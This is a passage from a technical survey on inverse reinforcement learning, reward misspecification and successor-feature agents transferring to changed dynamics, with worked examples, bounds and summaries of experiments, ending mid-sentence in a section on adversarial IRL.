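Comparing the rewards number by number would give a poor distance. For an agent that chooses among three doors, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 recommend the same choices as rewards of 101, 100 and 99. Rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 are numerically close to −0.01, 0 and 0.01 but recommend the opposite. Skalse and Abate therefore use a STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". Among all rewards that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, let $c(R)$ be the one with the smallest sum of squares. Dividing $c(R)$ by its length gives the standardised reward $s(R)$, or zero if $c(R)$ is zero, and the distance is

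$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\|s(R_1)-s(R_2)\|$$

For the doors, standardising subtracts the average and rescales, so the distance is 0 in the first comparison and 1 in the second. In general, a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss of true reward, relative to the range of available returns. But each STARC distance applies to only one transition function and one discount factor.

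### A slightly wrong discount or transition function

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), the same researchers asked only whether the learned reward has exactly the right optimal policies. They proved that a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities is not guaranteed to find such a reward. They added that if the assumptions are nearly right, the resulting policies will "presumably" be similar.

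Their later paper shows that this cannot be guaranteed either. If the learner's discount factor differs from the demonstrator's at all, the usual assumptions about demonstrators are not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, provided that actions make some difference in the environment. The same holds for the transition probabilities. A constant reward, which recommends nothing, is at distance 0.5 from every reward that prefers some policies to others. A learner with a minutely wrong discount factor therefore has no better guarantee than one that ignores the data. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards at distance 0.5 as nearly at right angles, but by their formula the angle is 60 degrees, and a right angle gives 0.71.)

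A variant of the earlier detour example, where shaping cancelled at only one discount factor, shows how this happens. A demonstrator can go home at once for a reward of 0, or enter a waiting room and leave it one step later. The true reward is 0 for entering and 1 for leaving. The demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9, so waiting is worth 0.9. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, so any rewards $u$ for entering and $v$ for leaving fit the behaviour if $u+0.91v=0.9$.

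| Learned reward for entering | Learned reward for leaving | Value of waiting at 0.91 | Value of waiting at 0.9 | Choice at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.9 | 0.89 | Wait |
| −8.2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Wait |
| −90.1 | 100 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Go home |

The estimate is off by the error in the discount factor times $v$. If the learner had assumed 0.901, a reward of 1,000 for leaving would have caused the same harm, so no error is small enough to be harmless for all rewards. But if rewards cannot exceed 10, the agent still chooses correctly.

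An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.91 waits, as the demonstrator does, whichever reward it has learned. The error appears only when someone corrects the discount factor but keeps the learned reward. Storing the parts separately is supposed to make them easy to replace, but here the learner fitted the reward to the wrong discount factor.

When the learner assumes the wrong transition probabilities, S′-redistribution causes the same problem that shaping causes here. In both cases, the rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies the same way only in the environment the learner wrongly assumes, so an ambiguity that would be harmless under correct assumptions becomes harmful.

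Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A demonstrator who hardly cares about the outcome chooses almost at random, and reversing the reward barely changes those choices. A small error can therefore lead the learner to infer a reward with the wrong sign, as in the earlier example. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because shaping can make a reward larger without changing behaviour.

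These are all worst-case results, in which a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may remove the bad pairs. For example, if only one transition has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the demonstrator's actual reward must satisfy the restriction, or the restriction becomes another false assumption.

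### Why other bounds are more hopeful

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which a better model of the demonstrator does guarantee a better reward. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, with true values $\theta^*$ and learned values $\tilde\theta$. They measure the error in the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true policy $\pi^*$, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their bound is

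$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The left side averages over possible datasets, and the right side averages over the states that the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrator's beliefs about the transition probabilities are off by a total of at most $\Delta$ for any state and action, the divergence is at most $2|A|R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A similar bound holds when the discount factor is wrong.

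With four actions, rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.02$, the bound on the divergence is 16, which is too large to be very useful. Because the left side is a squared error, halving the bound on the parameter error requires reducing $\Delta$ to a quarter of its value. Still, the bound shrinks to zero as the false belief approaches the truth, whereas the bound of Skalse and Abate never falls below 0.5.

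The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues rule out the ambiguity by assumption. They require a single reward to fit the data best. They also require strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least $c$ in every direction the parameters can change. In the waiting room, moving along the line $u+0.91v=0.9$ changes no probability in the learner's model, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The assumption excludes exactly the directions that Skalse and Abate use for their counterexamples.

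Hong and colleagues give no bound on the loss in a new environment because, they argue, some dynamics amplify small disagreements between rewards. This amplification is limited when rewards are weighted sums of known features, because the earlier bound of $2\phi_{\max}\|w-\tilde w\|/(1-\gamma)$ on the loss from wrong weights holds under any dynamics if the agent plans correctly. Combining this bound with Hong and colleagues' result guarantees transfer, but only where the training data already determine the reward.

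Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the hopeful view in similarly favourable conditions. Each test had only one unknown, which was the reward at the goal in three grid worlds and the position of the landing pad in a spacecraft landing game. The simulated demonstrators in the grid worlds underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily. Ten people also played the landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. In every test, the error in the reward shrank as the assumed policy approached the real one. But with a single unknown, the learner could not offset one large false reward with another, as the learner in the waiting room did.

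Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier guarantee for two environments is similarly optimistic because it assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. It does hold when demonstrators are slightly irrational, since the environments determine the reward up to a constant and the rewards are bounded.

### Goals or irrationality

The learner at the bridge would have done better if it had allowed for false beliefs. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer both a demonstrator's biases and their reward from behaviour alone. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all biases and mistakes. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

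Someone who always takes the stairs might enjoy climbing, might care about nothing and climb out of habit, or might hate climbing and reliably choose whatever they hate. Reversing both the reward and the planner, which maps rewards to behaviour, leaves all behaviour unchanged, so watching the person in more environments would not reveal the reversal. For any policy an agent adopts on the person's behalf, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes that policy's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

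Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the behaviour itself needs only a few extra instructions to produce a complete but useless explanation, such as "the person wants to do exactly what they do". They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it must specify every bias in detail. For instance, it would have to include why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

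This last step is an informal conjecture. If goals and biases do generate the behaviour, a program that describes them might be the shortest way to produce it, and the useless explanations would then be slightly longer. The reversed-sign problem would remain, because reversing both parts takes only a few instructions and observing more behaviour cannot distinguish the two versions.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A few such assumptions might be enough. A theorem of Skalse and Abate gives a precise example. The learner assumes that the demonstrator is noisily optimal, but the real one merely takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner knows the discount factor and the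 dynamics, it will still find a reward with the right optimal policies, so even this modest assumption about the demonstrator rules out the reversed reward.

Identifying the best action in one environment doesn't secure transfer, because knowing which action is best doesn't show how much better it is than the others. Suppose three actions lead to outcomes worth 1, 0.9 and 0, but the learner infers values of 1, 0.4 and 0. The first action is best under both sets of values. If a new environment offers only the middle outcome or an even chance of the other two, the learner takes the gamble because it values the gamble at 0.5 and the middle outcome at 0.4. The gamble is in fact worth 0.5, but the middle outcome is worth 0.9.

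Knowing the type of bias also matters in practice. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. The learner inferred the reward far less accurately when it wrongly assumed noisy optimality than when it knew the demonstrator's bias. In one grid world, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon. A learner that assumes the demonstrator can plan that far ahead concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better.

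### Low average error, large loss

Even with correct assumptions about people, a learner may judge its reward by the wrong test. A common test compares predicted with true rewards, or predicted with actual preferences, on data like the training data. But an agent that optimises the learned reward seeks out whatever that reward overvalues, including things that are rare in the data.

Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of each state and action in the data, and let $\epsilon$ be the average size of the reward error over those data. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends on each state and action. The value error for that policy is then at most

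$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}$$

The loss from optimising the learned reward is at most this quantity for the truly best policy plus the same quantity for the policy the agent ends up with. Even when $\epsilon$ is small, this bound can be large if either policy spends much of its time where there is little data. If the data omit a state altogether, as with outcome C, there is no bound.

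Suppose an agent chooses once among 10,000 actions, which are equally common in the data. One action is worth 1, another is worth −4 and the rest are worth 0. The learned reward is correct except that it gives the harmful action 1.1. The average error is only 0.00051, but an agent that maximises the learned reward picks the harmful action and gets −4 instead of 1.

Developers often restrain such an agent by penalising departures from a reference policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the resulting policy multiplies each action's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's learned reward. If the factor is $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty, the agent in this example picks the harmful action 0.03 per cent of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 65 per cent at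 $\lambda=0.1$, although the learned reward and its average error are the same in both cases. With the stronger penalty, the agent also picks the good action no more than 0.03 per cent of the time.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports this pattern in several benchmark tasks, where rewards with minimal test error led to poor policies once an agent optimised them. One remedy is to refit the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results in text summarisation and chatbot training, but reweighting cannot add examples that are missing from the data.

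New dynamics, like further optimisation, change where the agent spends its time. Even if a reward passed every test in one building, an agent optimising it no harder in another building may encounter mostly unfamiliar states.

### Rewards for states that do not exist

An agent that plans with a learned model also needs rewards for the states that the model predicts, and a flawed model predicts states that never occur. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem in a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit in the middle of a target earns 20, and any other hit earns 10. The shape of the explosion shows the kind of hit.

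Talvitie's dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of the current one. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model predicts the explosion incorrectly. The resulting screen never occurs in the real environment, so no real data determine its reward. A "perfect" reward function, which detects every real explosion, detects none on this screen and returns 0, so the planner counts only the penalty for shooting.

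The remedy is to train the reward on the model's mistakes. Talvitie runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and teaches the reward model to predict the *real* reward from the *model's* screen. If $s_t$ is the real state and $z_t$ the model's state at step $t$, the average error in the planner's values over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|$$

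The result requires a deterministic game and simulated action sequences that do not depend on the state. It has no separate term for errors in the dynamics, because an incorrectly predicted screen does no harm if the reward predicted for it is correct.

In the version with the small patch, Talvitie trained the dynamics model to correct its own accumulating errors. Planning with that model still failed when the reward function was perfect, and worked poorly with a reward function learned from real screens. With a reward function trained on screens the model generated, it performed nearly as well as planning with a perfect model.

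Learning the dynamics model and the reward separately does harm here, even though each is as good as it can be by its own standard. But training them together makes it harder to replace just one. A blurry prediction that means a perfect hit under the old model may mean a miss under a better one, so anyone who improves the model has to retrain the reward too.

### What a separate reward lets people inspect

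An inspector who examines a single stored value for crossing the icy bridge sees only 0.4. If dynamics and reward are stored separately, the inspector sees the same estimate as 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1). They can compare the 0.3 with records of falls, without knowing anything about rewards, and can ask whether a fall is really no worse than a missed crossing. With successor features, the inspector can also see how much each feature contributes to a decision and list the features that were always zero in training, which would include outcome C.

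Such an inspection works only if the inspector knows roughly what the reward should be. The false penalty of 1 looks plausible to anyone who has not thought about broken bones. Strange numbers may still be harmless, since the −90.1 and 100 in the waiting room lead to the right choice there as long as the discount factor stays at 0.91. The inspector cannot tell from the numbers which discount factor, dynamics or beliefs the learner assumed when it inferred them, so whoever stores a reward for later use would have to record those assumptions with it.

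Checking each part separately also misses faults in how the parts work together, as in Talvitie's game, where the reward function was correct for every real screen. An inspector can notice a weight of zero on outcome C, but inspecting either part won't reveal an outcome for which nobody defined a feature.

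## Experiments with successor-feature agents in changed environments

The theory bounds how badly an agent that stores its predictions and reward weights separately can fail, but doesn't predict how often it will fail. Researchers have been building such agents since 2016, first for tasks that differ only in reward and later for environments whose dynamics also change. These agents almost always receive the correct reward in the new setting, so the experiments provide much more evidence about the effects of outdated predictions than about those of wrong rewards.

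### When only the reward changes

Barreto and colleagues tested their method in a simulated four-room building, where the agent picked up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, the reward for each class changed to a new random value between −1 and 1, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Their method clearly outperformed both ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values directly, and a method that reused old policies without successor features. The policy-reuse method earned roughly twice as much reward as Q-learning.

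One version of the agent received features that predicted the reward exactly, while others learned their features from the first 20 tasks. The versions with learned features seemed to reach good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because learned features are active almost everywhere, which gives the agent something to learn from at nearly every step.

In a second test, an agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent trained on only four of them, but practice on one target improved its performance on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. However, the designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as its features and told it which target to reach, so it already had everything it needed to represent the unfamiliar goals.

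Lehnert and colleagues found that this kind of transfer can depend on how the agent explores. On a 10 × 10 grid, they moved the goal to a different corner every 100 episodes and started the agent in the opposite corner, at least 18 steps away. An agent that kept its successor features between goals needed 34.5 steps per episode on average, compared with 99.5 for a matching agent that learned action values directly. After each change, both agents began by acting completely at random, then gradually reduced the share of random actions to one in ten.

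When Lehnert and colleagues instead fixed the share of random actions at 30 per cent, the successor-feature agent learned only the first goal. It reached the 200-step limit on the next goals and succeeded again only when a goal like the first one returned. Its stored predictions described the route to the old corner, and it didn't explore enough to replace them. Transfer therefore needed a burst of random actions even though the dynamics had not changed, and such a burst could cause harm in a place with real hazards.

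### Retraining in a new maze

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016) also changed the environment. Their simulated robot saw a maze through a camera and could stand still, turn left or right, or drive one metre forward. It lost 0.04 points per step and 0.96 for a collision, and gained 1 at the goal. After learning one maze, it moved either to a maze with extra walls or to one with the obstacles and goal in new places.

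The robot started in the new maze with its old features, successor features and reward weights, and retrained all three. It came close to the best possible performance much faster than a robot that learned from scratch. However, a conventional deep Q-network (DQN) retrained in the same way learned about as fast, so separating predictions from reward brought no clear advantage for performance in the new maze.

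The difference appeared when the robots went back to the old maze. In the harder of the two transfers, the successor-feature robot still reached the old goal from all 50 starting positions, in 13.8 steps on average, compared with 10.1 for a planner with a perfect map. The retrained DQN succeeded from only four. The successor-feature robot had kept its old predictions and learned a linear map from its new features back to the old ones, whereas retraining had overwritten what the DQN had learned. This result is mainly about memory, since saving a copy of the old DQN would also have preserved the skill.

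Like Barreto and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues remark that a change in dynamics alone would require retraining only the successor features. Their main procedure retrains everything, so it doesn't test this. It also shows a practical obstacle to keeping the old weights, since each weight has meaning only in relation to its feature. If retraining changes what the third feature measures, the old third weight no longer expresses the same preference.

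They also moved an agent from a simulated maze to a real one, using depth images. To spare the robot days of driving, they recorded images at every position in advance and trained the agent on those. It performed satisfactorily after about 60,000 steps, equivalent to roughly eight hours of real driving. The robot then drove through real mazes.

### Adapting with a thousand observations

*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses successor features from the old environment as noisy measurements of the new ones, rather than only as a starting point for retraining. It feeds these measurements into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from scattered measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

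In their tests, Abdolshah and colleagues give measurements from the new environment a noise variance of 0.01 and add 0.1 for measurements from old environments. One new measurement therefore counts as much as 11 old ones at the same state and action. As new measurements accumulate, they outweigh the old predictions, and the researchers prove that the remaining uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

The model assumes that the errors in old predictions are independent, but a change in dynamics usually produces errors in the same direction. Locking the door to room 1 in the row of seven rooms, for example, makes the old predictions for walking left too optimistic in every room to the right of the door. Until enough new measurements arrive, averaging many of these predictions lowers the model's uncertainty without making it more accurate.

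Abdolshah and colleagues gave their agent 1,000 observations in each new environment to adapt its predictions and estimate the reward weights from the rewards it received. They then stopped all learning and measured the reward it earned. They compared it with two other successor-feature agents, one that fine-tuned its old predictions and one that looked for a linear map from old predictions to new ones, an idea taken from Zhang and colleagues. Their agent earned the most reward in all three tests, but the tests are not equally informative about dynamics.

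In the first experiment, the 12 source mazes and the target maze had obstacles and goals in different places. The agent could walk through an obstacle but lost 50 points for doing so. Moving an obstacle therefore changed the reward for entering a square but not how the agent moved, so the experiment mostly tested a change in reward.

The second test did change the dynamics. The agent learned to balance a 0.5-metre pole on a moving cart and then had to balance a 3-metre pole.

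In the third test, the agent collected objects on a grid. The new environment added random movements five per cent of the time and a new square that ended the episode and deducted 1 point. This square resembles outcome C, the bad outcome that the agent in the earlier example never encountered in training. But here the agent could discover the penalty by entering the square during its first 1,000 steps, so the test doesn't show what an agent without that feedback would do.

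### Dynamics that keep drifting

In many real environments the dynamics change gradually, as when a floor becomes slippery or a machine wears out. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studied agents that must keep learning as this happens. In a four-room building, the probability that a random action replaced the agent's chosen one rose and fell in a noisy wave. In a physics simulator, the mass of four walking or running bodies, the most complex of which was a humanoid, changed every ten episodes.

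The researchers wanted to know whether such agents fail because they adapt too slowly or because they forget too quickly. Some of their agents regularly reset part of their network to make it more adaptable. Others protected what they had learned, and the best of these used a mechanism modelled on how connections between brain cells may stabilise. The agent keeps a chain of copies of its network's parameters, $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$, and only the first copy learns directly from experience. Every copy between the two ends of the chain then moves a little towards its neighbours:

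$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta_k\big(g_{k-1}(\theta_{k-1}-\theta_k)+g_k(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)\big)$$

The step size $\eta_k$ and the strengths $g_k$ get smaller along the chain, so later copies change more slowly. A brief disturbance barely changes them, and they pull the first copy back towards what has worked for a long time.

Agents that protected what they had learned did better than agents that reset part of it. Applying the chain to successor features worked best under strong drift, but applying it to ordinary action values worked best under mild drift, when the mass varied by a quarter of the largest change the simulator could handle. Making the ordinary networks larger did not close the gap on the humanoid.

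The bodies had a constant goal, to move forward, so the advantage under strong drift can't come from exchanging one reward for another. Chua and colleagues attribute it to more stable predictions. Their training method makes the separation looser than the name suggests, however, because it minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\psi(s',a')^\top w-\psi(s,a)^\top w\Big)^2$$

which only requires the *product* of predictions and weights to be right. With weights of 1 and 1, predictions of 3 and 5 give the same value as predictions of 5 and 3. If the weights later change to 1 and 0, the values are 3 and 5, and at most one of them is correct. An agent that has trained with a single reward can thus have excellent values and unreliable successor features. In the four-room test the rewards for two boxes swapped several times, which gives the predictions a more demanding test, but there too the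 agent kept learning.

### Telling the agent the dynamics

All these agents need new experience to correct their predictions. Nikulski and colleagues tested whether an agent that knows how the dynamics have changed can correct its predictions without new experience. They used a textbook grid of 3 × 4 cells, with one blocked cell, one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. Each step carried a small penalty. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability $p$ and otherwise slipped to one side or the other.

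The best behaviour in this small world depends on the step penalty and on how slippery the floor is. If each step carries a large penalty, the agent should head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. If the floor is slippery, the agent should take a longer route that stays away from the bad exit, but if the floor is firm, it can walk right past that exit.

The agents trained in four environments, one for each pairing of a $p$ of 0.65 or 0.95 with a step penalty of 0.02 or 0.2. The researchers then tested them on 620 combinations of $p$ from 0.65 to 0.95 and penalties from 0.01 to 0.2.

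| Agent | Training environments | Average error in values | States with the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and dynamics both explicit | 4 | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Standard method, only reward explicit | The same 4 | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Explicit method, trained on varied rewards only | 2 | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Explicit method, trained on varied dynamics only | 2 | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The first two agents learned from the same environments, so the difference between them comes from the representation. The standard agent learned a single compromise between the two floors, and its values were most accurate when $p$ was just below 0.8, close to the average of the two settings of $p$ it had trained on. The explicit agent had half the error and chose the wrong action in about one state in sixteen, compared with about one in eight for the standard agent.

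The agent in the last row had the least accurate values of the four but ranked second in choosing actions, since a value can be far off without changing which action looks best. Value error alone can therefore be a misleading measure of transfer. Action accuracy also counts a wrong move beside the bad exit the same as a harmless detour, so these percentages don't measure how much true reward the agents lost.

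The test also covers an easy kind of change. Its floors differ from the training floors only in how slippery they are, which one number describes, and that number stays within the range seen in training. The test does not include other kinds of change, such as a locked door.

The researchers gave the successor-feature agent the true reward weights and the true dynamics, which isolated how well it combined the two but ruled out any error in the reward. In a follow-up test, the agent had to estimate both from interaction. Over the first 50 steps, it adapted in all the new environments, while the standard agent adapted in only some. But the successor-feature agent still saw the true reward throughout, so it could correct a bad estimate.

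### Inferring the dynamics from one trajectory

Usually nobody can tell an agent the exact dynamics of a new place. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, let the agent work them out from a short recording. Behavioural foundation models are agents that train on large amounts of behaviour without any rewards and then receive a task in the form of a reward function. Many of them use forward–backward representations, which approximate the successor representation by a product of two learned functions:

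$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of state $s'$ in the training data and $z$ is a list of numbers that selects a policy. Multiplying by the reward and summing over all states gives the value:

$$Q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s')$$

The agent sets $z$ equal to the sum, so the value becomes $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, and it picks the action with the highest value. $F$ acts as the successor features and $z$ as the reward weights. Because $z$ also selects the policy, the agent has a continuous range of policies and doesn't need a separate store for each old task.

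This design has no input that describes the dynamics, so if the training data come from several environments, $F$ averages over them. Suppose the path to the goal goes through a door on the left in half of the training mazes and a door on the right in the other half. At a junction between the doors, the averaged predictions make left and right look equally good, although in every maze one of them leads into a wall. Bobrin and colleagues observed this kind of averaging even in mazes from the training set.

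They added a network that reads a series of transitions without rewards and summarises the dynamics in a vector $h$, which becomes an extra input to $F$. In a further version, the agent also draws the policy vectors $z$ from a region around $h$ during training, so that policies for different dynamics don't interfere with each other. In a new environment, the agent receives one recording of random behaviour, computes $h$ and acts without further training.

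The table shows scores under dynamics that were not in the training data. Higher is better, and the scales differ between columns. In the first two tests the walls moved. In the third, wind blew on a four-legged robot from new directions, and in the last, friction fell below its training range.

| Agent | Four rooms | Maze with a moving point | Robot in wind | Scene with low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
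| Standard forward–backward | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| HILP, another reward-free method | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| Told the number of its environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Infers the dynamics | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Infers the dynamics, policies kept apart | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

In the first two tests, the standard agent did no better than one that moved at random. The agent in the third row received a label that identified each training environment. It was the best or nearly the best in familiar environments, with scores of 0.90, 0.92, 780 and 0.95, but its scores fell sharply everywhere else. A separate slot for the dynamics therefore helps in a new environment only if it describes how that environment resembles the old ones, which a label can't do.

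In the maze with the moving point, even the best agent's score fell from 0.88 under familiar dynamics to 0.55 under new ones. The agent also needed a recording at least as long as a whole episode, which was 100 steps in the first two tests. Bobrin and colleagues caution that random exploration may not reveal enough in more complex environments. In a hazardous environment, random exploration could also cause the damage that the recording was supposed to prevent.

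When a forward–backward agent fails in a changed environment, outdated predictions may be only part of the reason, because these agents also make errors in the environment they trained for. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found such errors in the agents' estimates of future visits to a state. These estimates should never be negative, but many were, and others were far too large. One cause is that an agent that learns from recordings also evaluates actions that nobody took in them, and it tends to choose those it overestimates. Zheng and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping the agent close to the recorded actions and using more expressive networks.

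### Where the reward came from

All of these agents had access to the true reward in the new setting:

| Test | What changed | Source of the reward in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in four rooms | Reward | Agent observes it |
| Arm with 12 targets | Reward | Researchers supply it |
| Goal in four corners | Reward | Agent observes it |
| Mazes seen through a camera | Walls, obstacles and goal | Agent observes it |
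| Mazes, pole and objects with Gaussian processes | Dynamics, reward or both | Agent observes it for 1,000 steps |
| Drifting slip and body mass | Dynamics, and sometimes reward | Agent observes it |
| 3 × 4 grid | Dynamics and step penalty | Researchers supply it, or agent observes it |
| Forward–backward agents | Dynamics | Researchers supply it |

The limit of the grid test therefore also applies to the others, because an agent that observes the reward can correct a wrong weight. None of these studies froze the weights learned in one environment and tested whether they still produced good behaviour under new dynamics.

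Such a test would not be difficult to build. An experimenter could put a harmful object in a part of the maze that the agent can't reach during training, and open a door to it after training. Four agents would face the new maze, one for each combination of old or updated predictions and learned or correct weights, as in the earlier example with outcome C. Comparing how much true reward each agent lost would show how much harm comes from the old predictions, the learned weights and the two together.

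A forward–backward agent can also miss part of a correct reward function. The agent computes $z$ as an average over recorded states, usually from a limited sample labelled with rewards. If lava makes up one in 10,000 recorded states, a sample of 1,000 contains none about 90 per cent of the time. The penalty for lava then has no effect on $z$, even though the reward function includes it. If the recordings contain no lava, a larger sample doesn't help.

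The experiments show that outdated or averaged predictions cause serious failures, sometimes reducing performance to the level of random behaviour, and that giving the agent a usable description of the dynamics prevents many of these failures. It is less clear whether successor features are the best basis for such an agent, because the comparisons are mostly with other agents that store long-run predictions or values, and seldom with one that learns a model of single steps and plans with it.

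### Caution and constraints

Researchers have also proposed successor-feature methods designed specifically for safety. Risk-aware successor features account for how much the return varies as well as its average, and safety-constrained transfer limits how often the agent may act dangerously. Both fit easily into the algebra, which also shows where they would help in a changed environment.

For risk, the agent needs the covariance matrix $\Sigma^\pi(s,a)$ of the discounted feature totals in addition to their average. The variance of the return is then $w^\top\Sigma^\pi w$, and a cautious agent can rank actions by

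$$\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w-\lambda\,w^\top\Sigma^\pi(s,a)\,w$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. New weights change both terms at once, without new experience.

In the example with outcome C, action 1 always led to A in training, so its stored variance is zero and more caution doesn't change the choice. If the agent learns that action 1 now leads to C three times in ten but still gives C a weight of 0, the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.21. The agent then prefers the safe action, worth 0.5, whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.95. Caution can therefore compensate for a missing penalty, because the agent avoids the gamble without knowing how bad C is. This works only if the agent gives A and C different weights, since the variance would otherwise still be zero. If C were in fact harmless, the same caution would lower the agent's average reward by 0.2 with no benefit.

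To add a constraint, a designer chooses a second list of weights, $c$, for how dangerous each feature is. The agent may take only actions whose expected danger, $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top c$, stays below a limit. If the designer gives C a danger of 1 and sets the limit at 0.1, an agent with updated predictions rejects action 1 because its expected danger is 0.3, even though the reward weight for C is missing. An agent with old predictions takes action 1 because it expects no danger, and so does an agent whose designer never thought of C. Constraints therefore help when the designer knows that a feature is dangerous but the learned reward leaves it out.

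### How large the agents have become

Since the first grid experiments, researchers have tested these agents with more complex bodies and environments. Zhang and colleagues drove a wheeled robot through real mazes, and Chua and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid while its mass changes. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies forward–backward representations to general humanoid control. Its agent learns in a simulator without rewards, using recorded human-like motion, and can then follow a given movement or pursue a new reward without retraining.

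Researchers still test only modest changes in dynamics. Bobrin and colleagues cite a robot dataset covering 22 kinds of robot body, for which training a separate agent per body would be impractical. Their own tests change walls, wind or friction, and they acknowledge this narrow range as a limitation. Nikulski and colleagues' agent has so far worked on a 12-cell grid, using features the researchers supplied.

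## Experiments with learned rewards carried into new environments

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, unlike those who study successor features, test learned rewards under new dynamics, usually in simulation. They train an expert on a true reward, record its behaviour and let a learner infer a reward from the recordings. They then change the environment, train a new policy there on the learned reward, and score this policy by the true reward, which the learner never saw. Since the new policy carries over no predictions from the old environment, a low score means either the learned reward is wrong or the training didn't find the best policy for it.

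Two other policies serve as reference points for the one trained on the learned reward. One is trained on the true reward in the changed environment and shows what score is attainable. The other is trained to imitate the expert in the original environment, then used in the changed one without further training. If the policy trained on the learned reward doesn't score higher than the imitator, learning the reward has brought no benefit.

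### Separate terms for reward and shaping

The best-known algorithm tested this way is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues. It trains two networks in turn. One is a policy that learns to behave like the expert. The other, a discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the policy's. The discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

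$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $f$ is a learned function. The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. It therefore earns more for transitions that resemble the expert's, plus a bonus for randomness.

Training ends when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator cannot distinguish the two. Then $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the entangled reward described earlier. If the expert picks one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, $f$ is −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second.

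AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a shaping term built from a second function $h$:

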